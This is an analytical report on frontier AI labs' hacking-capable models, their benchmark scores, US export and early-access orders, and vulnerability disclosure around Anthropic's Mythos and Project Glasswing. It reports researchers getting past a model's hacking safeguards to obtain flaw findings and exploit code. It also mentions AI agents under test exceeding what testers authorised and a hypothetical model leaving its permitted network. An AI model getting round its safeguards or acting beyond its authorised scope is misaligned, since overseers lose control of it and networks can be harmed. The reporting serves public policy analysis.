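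Coding and hacking scores could be perfectly correlated even if a lab gave its models extra training in hacking. For example, if it devoted one training task in twenty to security every year, both scores would rise together.

### The model that OpenAI did train to find flaws

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes this coding model as the first that the company "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The announcement compares it with two predecessors on three relevant tests. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model has to write a patch for a realistic software problem. In Terminal-Bench, it has to do jobs at a command line, such as setting up a server. In the hacking challenges, it has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text.

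| Score in % | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6 | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 77.3 |
| Hacking challenges | 67.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |

Between the two Codex models, patch-writing barely improved while the hacking score rose by ten points, as one would expect if the direct training had worked. But the command-line score rose by 13 points, and hacking challenges involve a lot of command-line work. The score for operating ordinary desktop software also rose, from 38.2% to 64.7%. A general improvement in using computers might therefore explain the hacking result, even if the security training had no effect.

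The Codex version of GPT-5.2, which is tuned for programming, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on both coding tests but was no better at hacking. Three models are a small sample, but they suggest that hacking improves along with something broader than coding ability. Carrying out a long task on a computer without losing track may matter more than writing good patches, and Anthropic's account also lists autonomy and reasoning alongside code.

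### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI grades its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model it treated as "High". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the company applied this level as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a model at this level as one that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The article says OpenAI had determined that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, which is more than the company claimed.

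A model is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out this level for its next model, Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached it.

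The evidence comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host computer.

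Those seven months show how fast the skill grew but give little evidence of where it came from. OpenAI was already training models specifically to find flaws when the period began, and it has not said how much of this training Astra received. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the August assessment followed advances in both agentic coding (in which the model works through a programming task by itself) and cybersecurity, which either explanation would predict.

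The announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex presents the security training as help for defenders, and commercial demand for such help is evident. OpenAI says its code-checking product has scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the first outside users of Anthropic's Mythos Preview were selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Project Glasswing's members include CrowdStrike, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

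The strict form of the general-ability view, that labs need no security training at all, does not match what OpenAI does. A looser form could still be true, in which coding ability supplies most of the skill, software and security companies would pay for the rest, and defence customers are unnecessary.

### Labs that do not sell to the Pentagon

Chinese labs offer a rough comparison because the Pentagon and the NSA are not their customers. These labs may have military customers at home, so they don't reliably show what happens without any defence demand. But if American defence contracts had added much hacking skill to American models, Chinese models should be further behind in hacking than in everything else.

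GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, is about as far behind American models in hacking as it is in general ability. Z.ai released it in June 2026, with weights that anybody can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it matched the best American models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and a model from nearly seven months earlier on long network attacks. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on a long network attack.

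However, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, and found it significantly worse than the newest American models at writing exploits. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The test covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The American models managed to run code of their own choosing on an average of 20 of the 41, and Kimi K3 on none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model handled long attacks better than GLM-5.2 but also had no verified success on the firm's hardest set.

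American labs may have trained specially for this last stage. But the ten-step arithmetic predicts the same pattern without special training, since a model that is slightly less reliable at every step will almost never finish a long exploit. The Decoder also suggests that Kimi K3's weakness may be due to distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese labs do this with American models, some of their models' hacking skill comes from those American models, and the comparison is weaker evidence of what a lab would produce by itself.

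A wider comparison comes from Booz Allen, a large contractor to US defence and intelligence agencies. For Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the company set 18 American and Chinese models to attack a realistic corporate network and scored them from the network's own logs. Its Cyber Weapon Index is the average of two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for how far the model gets through a seven-stage intrusion. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, which gives it an index of 80, and was the only model to complete a full attack. All but one of the 18 got into the network. (Booz Allen has since revised some of the rankings.)

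Hacking skill is spread broadly across companies and countries with different customers, which fits the general-ability view. But the index doesn't measure ordinary coding, so it cannot show whether the best hackers are simply the best models. Booz Allen also has an interest in the answer, since it concludes that the United States must build and keep "overmatch" in offensive and defensive AI, and the government might well hire it to do that work. Still, Booz Allen finds that the software connecting a model to tools and memory can greatly amplify what an unchanged model does, and AISI makes a similar point.

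### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a change at one lab that did not occur at others. For example, two labs' models might each gain ten points per release on coding and ten on hacking. One lab then signs a contract with Cyber Command. Two releases later, its models are gaining 18 points per release on hacking and still ten on coding, while the other lab's gains have not changed. General coding ability would not explain the extra eight points, but a new product for banks' security teams might, if the lab had launched one at about the same time.

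The timing suggests that defence contracts may have contributed to gains in hacking skill, but the evidence is unclear. According to Just Security, Irregular found that frontier models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn. OpenAI received its Pentagon award in June 2025. But it was also releasing improved coding models in those months, and a contract signed in June had little time to affect models released that autumn. Mythos Preview is equally hard to interpret, because Anthropic released it after falling out with the Pentagon but presumably did much of the training while still a supplier.

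The kind of hacking skill that improves may be better evidence of a defence customer's influence than the amount of improvement. A bank's security team wants a model that finds flaws and proves they are real. It has much less use for one that can stay hidden in a network for months or break into a foreign army's radio equipment. Unusual gains in those two skills would point to a military or intelligence customer. Tests on AISI's simulated networks would not detect gains in staying hidden, because the networks contain no active defenders and the tests do not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

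A lab could answer part of the question directly by training two copies of a model, one with its security tasks and one without, and comparing how well they hack. If the copy trained without the tasks hacked nearly as well, general training would explain most of the skill. If it did much worse, the lab would still have to check its records to find out whether Cyber Command, a bank or its own safety testers had wanted the tasks.

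## The view that governments steer labs by controlling access, more than by buying

The third view is that the state influences offensive cyber capability mainly by deciding which other customers may have a lab's models. The Trump administration did this repeatedly in 2026 with models that are good at hacking. For a lab that sells all over the world, losing permission to sell could matter far more than winning a Pentagon contract. The demand-pull and general-ability views, by contrast, both treat the state as a buyer, and disagree about how much its purchases matter.

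The writers who come closest to this view worry mostly about presidential power and say little about what labs train. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the president now controls releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without authority from Congress. The centre is a progressive think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

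### The White House objects to a wider release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. When it planned to add roughly 70 more later that month, the White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal broke the story and Bloomberg followed with an account from an anonymous official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic declined to comment.

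Officials reportedly had two objections. One was security, since each additional user could misuse the model or leak it. They had some grounds for concern, because a small group from a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The other was computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less of it than its competitors. If 120 organisations shared the available chips, the government's use of the model might suffer.

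The access view depends mainly on the second objection, which implies that the administration wanted fewer civilian users so that agencies such as the NSA could get more out of the model. The Next Web's claim that the government "apparently sought to monopolise" Mythos goes beyond the evidence, which consists of anonymous remarks about a possible shortage.

On 2 June, about five weeks after the White House objected, Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis. This expansion added about twice as many organisations as the plan the White House had opposed. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* puts the number added at about 150, in more than 15 countries, and reports that Anthropic had first spent weeks working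 with the government and others. Officials may therefore have agreed to the larger expansion, but it is unclear what changed their minds.

### The June export order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Three days later Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

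The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and minor, and that applying the same standard to every lab would halt nearly all new releases. It later tested eight other models on the exploit, including a Chinese one and some much weaker ones of its own, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order did very little to keep hacking capability from foreigners.

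The shutdown also affected the government. Two anonymous sources told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. A US official quoted by The Economist's defence editor said the agency's red teams, which attack internal networks to test their security, had been allowed to use Mythos only through Glasswing. Other parts of the NSA may have kept older versions under earlier arrangements. This makes it less likely that the administration was reserving the best hacking model for its own agencies. The NSA probably lost access by accident, because the order covered only foreign nationals but Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users.

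Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic described them as a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. The date the NSA's red teams got it back, if they did, is not public.

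The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials expanded early access to its most important models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The order therefore led to tighter safeguards for the public and a closer relationship with the state. Anthropic mentions no change to the model's underlying skill.

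At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" because he had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release about two weeks later. Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and the timing makes this plausible. OpenAI attributed the limit to its ongoing engagement with the government.

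### Thirty days of early access

President Trump signed an executive order on testing ten days before the export order. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with each model before its release. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cuts this to at most 30 days.

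Under the scheme, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian agency for cyber defence) develop a classified test of how well models hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other outside partner receives it. The developer and the government together choose which "trusted partners" get it next. According to Mondaq, the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

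The order promises "the Federal Government" access to the model without naming the agencies that will use it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that various officials will take part in reviews, with no single office in charge. The NSA clearly has a central role, and its director, who decides which models are unusually good at hacking, also heads Cyber Command.

Early access could help an intelligence agency even if it never used the model in an attack. Suppose the NSA has been reading a foreign ministry's email through a flaw only it knows about. During the review, it tries a new model on the same email software, and the model finds the flaw in an afternoon. The agency now knows the ministry's security staff will probably find the flaw too once they have the model. It has up to a month to copy what it wants and look for another way in. It could also use the month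 to search other foreign software for new flaws.

The order makes access subject to conditions on confidentiality, use and disclosure, which might forbid such a search. But outsiders cannot check, because the detailed rules are secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration finished them by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies will learn the details. The rules were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) who has access and whether labs may share models with foreign governments. Axios' sources said the rules require secure storage and detailed logs of who uses each model. Logs would help catch an official who misused a model, but they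 would not prevent offensive use that the rules allow.

The order also creates a clearinghouse in which companies and the government coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Its purpose is defensive, but an agency that learns of a flaw before the patch is ready could exploit it. The order contains no rule on whether the NSA may do so.

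In December AI companies privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption immediately, although it and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other companies supported the government's advice. The public response was entirely defensive, but such weaknesses could also help the NSA read the foreign communications it intercepts. There is no public evidence that it has used the discovery in this way, and it is unclear whether the companies reported it through the June scheme.

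Meanwhile, the public has been learning less from government tests. In June, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November, the centre had been renamed CAISSI and informally told to report to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It was still not publishing its research. If that continues, outsiders will have less evidence about whether American models are improving at hacking faster than at other work.

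### What a lab stands to gain or lose

Control over access could encourage a lab to build models that are good at hacking, as long as it limits who can use them. Officials listen to a company that has something they want and adversaries lack. The same week the White House opposed the wider release of Mythos, it was preparing a way for agencies to use Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation. Mythos may have done more to repair Anthropic's standing in Washington than any concession on contract terms. Another lab could reasonably conclude that a strong cyber model, shared early with the government and withheld from most others, is worth having even if the NSA pays little for it.

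But the June order showed how expensive such a model can become. Anthropic lost its newest public product for 18 days, weeks after filing confidentially to list its shares. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American labs and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

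An invented example shows how a lab might weigh this. Suppose extra hacking training would bring in $40 million of profit from vetted buyers such as banks and intelligence agencies. It would also raise the chance that the government suspends the lab's main model from 5% to 25%. A suspension lasts 18 days and costs $10 million a day. The added risk therefore costs the lab

0.20 × 18 × $10 million = $36 million,

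and the training just about pays. If suspensions lasted 30 days, the added risk would cost $60 million and the lab would drop the training.

Now suppose that officials trust the lab, perhaps because it shares its models early and lets them help choose its customers. The extra training then raises the chance of a suspension by only five percentage points, an expected cost of $9 million, and the lab comes out $31 million ahead. So the same government power can discourage hacking skill at a lab that officials distrust and encourage it at one they trust. This also gives a lab a reason, apart from the value of its contracts, to stay close to the government.

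The lab could also put the extra skill into a separate model for vetted buyers, so that a suspension would not affect its main product. In the first version of the example, this is worth doing if the separate model costs less than $36 million (ignoring any sales of that model lost to a suspension). Anthropic had no separation of this kind in June, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards. Separation may not be feasible if hacking skill comes largely from general coding ability, because leaving it out would make the main model worse at programming. The lab would then have to rely on filters, as Anthropic did. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch.

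The NSA's threshold could lead a lab that wanted to avoid review to release several small improvements in place of one large one. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks wrote that the scheme applies only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to each new version of an existing model. The order also allows the agencies to share test results with developers, so the classified test could become a training target, as a buyer's benchmark could.

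The government could also ask for something in return for its approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that officials who can block a lab's revenue can "extract concessions". It is concerned with control over speech, but an administration could also ask for a permissive version of a model for military hackers. No such request is publicly known. Anthropic's published June commitments cover testing, information and joint research on AI security.

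### The case that this is ordinary security regulation

Defenders of these measures can point out that governments restrict many dangerous technologies without wanting them for themselves. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described models such as Mythos as a category of "cyber weapons". If that description is right, one would expect export controls and tests before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the executive order for starting to build the tests that any workable system of oversight would need.

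Labs have also asked for regulation of this kind. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called for compulsory testing on the day Trump signed the executive order, and that both companies had agreed to voluntary government tests in 2024. It adds that compulsory reviews would suit large, well-funded companies, so these requests may be partly self-interested.

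The details also suggest that the government was not trying to influence training. The export order followed a failure of safeguards, and a new classifier was part of the remedy. The executive order rules out compulsory licensing, and Sacks argued that 30 days is short enough for labs to comply without delaying their releases. In August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for the public, when most of the training is over, rather than early versions. Models with downloadable weights are exempt. In December the administration and six companies that had signed a voluntary accord set dates for internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and they don't limit how well a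 model may hack when someone tells it to.

This reply explains the June measures better than the April objection, because a regulator worried only about misuse would not care whether new users slowed down the government's own work. The arrangement also differs from most safety regulation because the NSA both decides which models need special handling and has hackers who could use them. Medicines regulators, for example, do not usually run hospitals that get each new drug a month before anyone else.

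Even so, a regulator can change what companies sell and when without changing what they know how to make, and the public evidence from 2026 fits that pattern. Any influence on training would most likely appear in later models. Anthropic's engineers will sit beside government testers for up to a month before each major release, and what they learn about the finished model's weaknesses may help them train the next one.

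## Whether labs should supply offensive cyber forces at all

People would disagree about whether labs should help military hackers even if defence customers had no effect on what labs train. One difficulty is that a software flaw that lets a spy into a foreign network usually also exposes people at home who use the same software.

### Reasons to supply

Supporters often argue that adversaries will use such models too. One person close to Anthropic's work with the NSA told the Financial Times that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran, according to the technology site TechSpot. On this reasoning, those countries are probably using similar tools already, so an early lead matters.

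General Paul Nakasone led both Cyber Command and the NSA in 2020, when he and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the command could manage the risk of escalation and that doing nothing was risky too. Sulmeyer later ran cyber policy at the Pentagon. In *Mythos and National Power*, a ChinaTalk interview about the Mythos model, he says an official's basic task is to bring leaders options, and that the model offers "a new set of options" for offence and espionage. If only the attacker has such a model and the defender doesn't know about the flaw, he adds, "it's pretty open season".

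Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, says in the same interview that a state would probably use Mythos for quiet intelligence gathering, or to establish itself in networks it might need later. He thinks these uses are more valuable than causing blackouts. His prediction helps the case for supply if spying on other governments is acceptable and cutting off their electricity is not. But a state could use a hidden foothold in a power company's network for either purpose, and the lab would not control which.

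Supporters also argue that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country uses force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News in February 2026, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this. In a statement that month, he supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" and agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. He refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but did not rule out hacking foreign governments.

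The democratic argument is strongest when voters and legislators can find out what the military does. Members of Congress can question a general in closed session, and the head of a lab is not elected. But the presidential guidance on cyber operations is classified, so the public cannot judge which operations count as "lawful".

Finally, a lab that takes part may keep some say over how the military uses its models, which it would give up by refusing. OpenAI defended its February agreement with the Pentagon partly on these grounds, saying that it would keep control of its safeguards and that employees with security clearances would stay involved. However, taking part does not guarantee that the customer will listen. Anthropic's attempt to keep its two limits led to the supply-chain risk designation.

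### Reasons to refuse

The plainest statement against supply is a 2018 letter from Google employees, which said that the company "should not be in the business of war". Thousands of employees were protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse the following year. More recent employee objections have been narrower. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon agreement, citing surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human approval.

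Also in 2018, Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises". They made no promise about attacks on a foreign army or ministry, so a signatory could supply Cyber Command and claim to have kept its word. Keeping the promise would be hard in practice, though, because armies and ministries use much of the same software as everyone else.

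Critics worry first about escalation. States have hacked each other for decades with few serious crises, partly because people calibrate each operation and can call it off, according to an article in Just Security. The article warns that highly autonomous agents would allow more operations at greater speed and could fail in ways that people understand less well. For example, a rival might mistake a badly controlled intrusion for an attack on its nuclear command systems.

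The same article suggests that a shortage of skilled people now limits how much states can hack. It cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as technical resources ran out. A lab that supplies a capable model relieves that shortage. However, the article does not conclude that labs should refuse. It argues that a ban is unlikely to work because states want these systems so badly, and proposes that high-risk operations require approval from senior officials and that states promise not to target nuclear command systems.

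Damage to civilian networks is easier to document. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, names WannaCry and NotPetya among the most damaging attacks of the past decade. Russian military hackers aimed NotPetya at Ukraine in 2017, but it spread to shipping and pharmaceutical companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. Neither attack involved a language model. Supporters of supply could argue that a better model would help an attacker build a tool that stops at its target. Whether military hackers would take that care depends on their orders as well as their skill.

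Another concern, raised by Khlaaf and Myers West, is that military work lowers a lab's safety standards. Secrecy could have a similar effect. Suppose an engineer working inside an agency sees a model ignore an instruction to stay on one network. The lab's safety team needs to know, but the engineer may not be able to describe the incident without revealing the target. The lab might then release the next model to the public with the same fault.

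Depending on one buyer is less dangerous for a lab with millions of other customers than it was for the small exploit companies. But the US government can also hold up sales to those customers, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, so a lab may find it hard to refuse the government even when it does not need the money.

In 2026, AI agents that labs were testing went beyond what their testers had authorised. Opponents of supply can argue that a lab that cannot contain an agent during a test should not give it to people who will use it against foreign networks. Supporters can reply that adversaries' agents will be no easier to control, and that the military needs the labs' engineers close by to contain its own agents.

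### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

The clearest conflict of interest arises from an ordinary discovery, such as a model finding a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and a foreign navy use. If someone reports the flaw to the manufacturer, it can write a patch that protects the hospitals once they install it, but the NSA loses a way into the navy's network. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, it can read the navy's traffic, but the hospitals remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

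The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the flaw. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had to sue to obtain an early version of the rules. In 2017 the White House published a full charter, which favours disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

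The process begins when an agency learns of a zero-day and submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies within one working day. Those agencies have five working days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree with the proposal to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they cannot agree after talking, an interagency board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the product's maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the case each year.

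When deciding whether to disclose a software flaw, board members are supposed to weigh how widely the software is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, what harm they could do with it and what the agencies would lose by disclosing it. The Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments sit on the board alongside the CIA and the Pentagon, so intelligence and defence agencies do not decide alone. The NSA is in an awkward position because it runs the secretariat and also uses many of the flaws. The charter also has a gap, because agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can prevent disclosure. For example, a company could sell the government a flaw on condition that it stay secret.

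Little is public about the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that had gone through its internal review. According to the first unclassified annual report, for 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of them after reconsidering earlier decisions. The report omits how many the government kept, so outsiders can't calculate a disclosure rate. Even a high rate wouldn't show that the risk is small, because the few flaws an agency keeps may be the most dangerous. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years before it warned Microsoft. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and two months later WannaCry spread through machines that still lacked it.

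AI puts strain on the government's process for deciding which software flaws to keep secret, because a committee that discloses a few dozen flaws a year may soon face thousands. In *After the Flood* (2026), Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process in the Obama White House, and Jason Healey argue that the process must change to handle the increase. They also point out that the NSA's hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers.

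A secret flaw also becomes less valuable if other people's models can find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that a given flaw stays secret for three years is 0.943³, or about 84%. If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50%, the chance would fall to 0.5³, or 12.5%. The agency would then get a much shorter period of useful spying in return for leaving hospitals exposed, so a board that weighs both would have more reason to favour disclosure.

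Recent events suggest that such flaws are becoming easier to find. In *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, Che describes a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, which a California security firm found in August 2026 with an OpenAI model. PHP's developers had a fix ready by late October, but attackers were trying to exploit the flaw before the developers could announce it. A week after the announcement, users had patched over a quarter of exposed services in the United States and 4% in China. An agency may therefore be able to use a flaw against targets that are slow to patch even after the software's maker has issued a fix, which gives the agency less reason to keep the flaw from the maker.

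### What Project Glasswing found

The partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos to defenders, began by examining their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that in the first month they had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

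Later figures are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of them were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations and that just over 9,300 patches had been released. Anthropic, which sells the model, estimates that the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

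Progress has been slower in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who used Anthropic's public records from early November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
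| Of those listed, real and not duplicates | 5,276 |
| Real, reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Real, not yet reported | 193 |
| Real and marked as fixed | 217 |

The fixes cover about 0.6% of everything found and 4% of the confirmed flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes since September. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since Anthropic said in May that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it.

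Many of the possible flaws may not be real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws. Anthropic had a better result in May, when outside firms checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as rated.

### Whether a lab has held anything back

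Anthropic now sells to people on both sides of the router problem. It promises software makers that it will report the flaws it finds, and the NSA reportedly uses its model for offensive work. An agency could ask the company to delay a report or to share it before the software maker gets it, or could suggest that the company scan some other program first. The last request would be the hardest to detect, because there would be no record of a flaw that nobody had looked for.

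There is no public evidence that a lab has kept a flaw secret for an agency to use. Anthropic's policy is to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first, and it has reported flaws that would have been useful for spying. One was in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. Mythos wrote an exploit for it that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's or email provider's website. The developers fixed the flaw after Anthropic reported it.

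In October Anthropic described attacks that an unreleased model had developed against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and said it had reported 62 flaws to Google, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026). One attack took photos and other data from a locked Android phone over a cable, which police and intelligence agencies would find very useful. Anthropic says Google has fixed the flaw behind that attack. Another outlet, The Hacker News, could not find the fix in public records, but this is weak grounds for suspicion because companies do not announce every fix.

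These cases show that Anthropic disclosed some valuable flaws, but not that it disclosed all of them. The best place to hide one would be the backlog, since more than 30,000 of the possible flaws in open-source software are not in the public ledger. The company's innocent explanation is that it does not have enough people to check them. In May it said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and by October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. An agency that wanted more time with a particular flaw could benefit from this delay without asking for anything.

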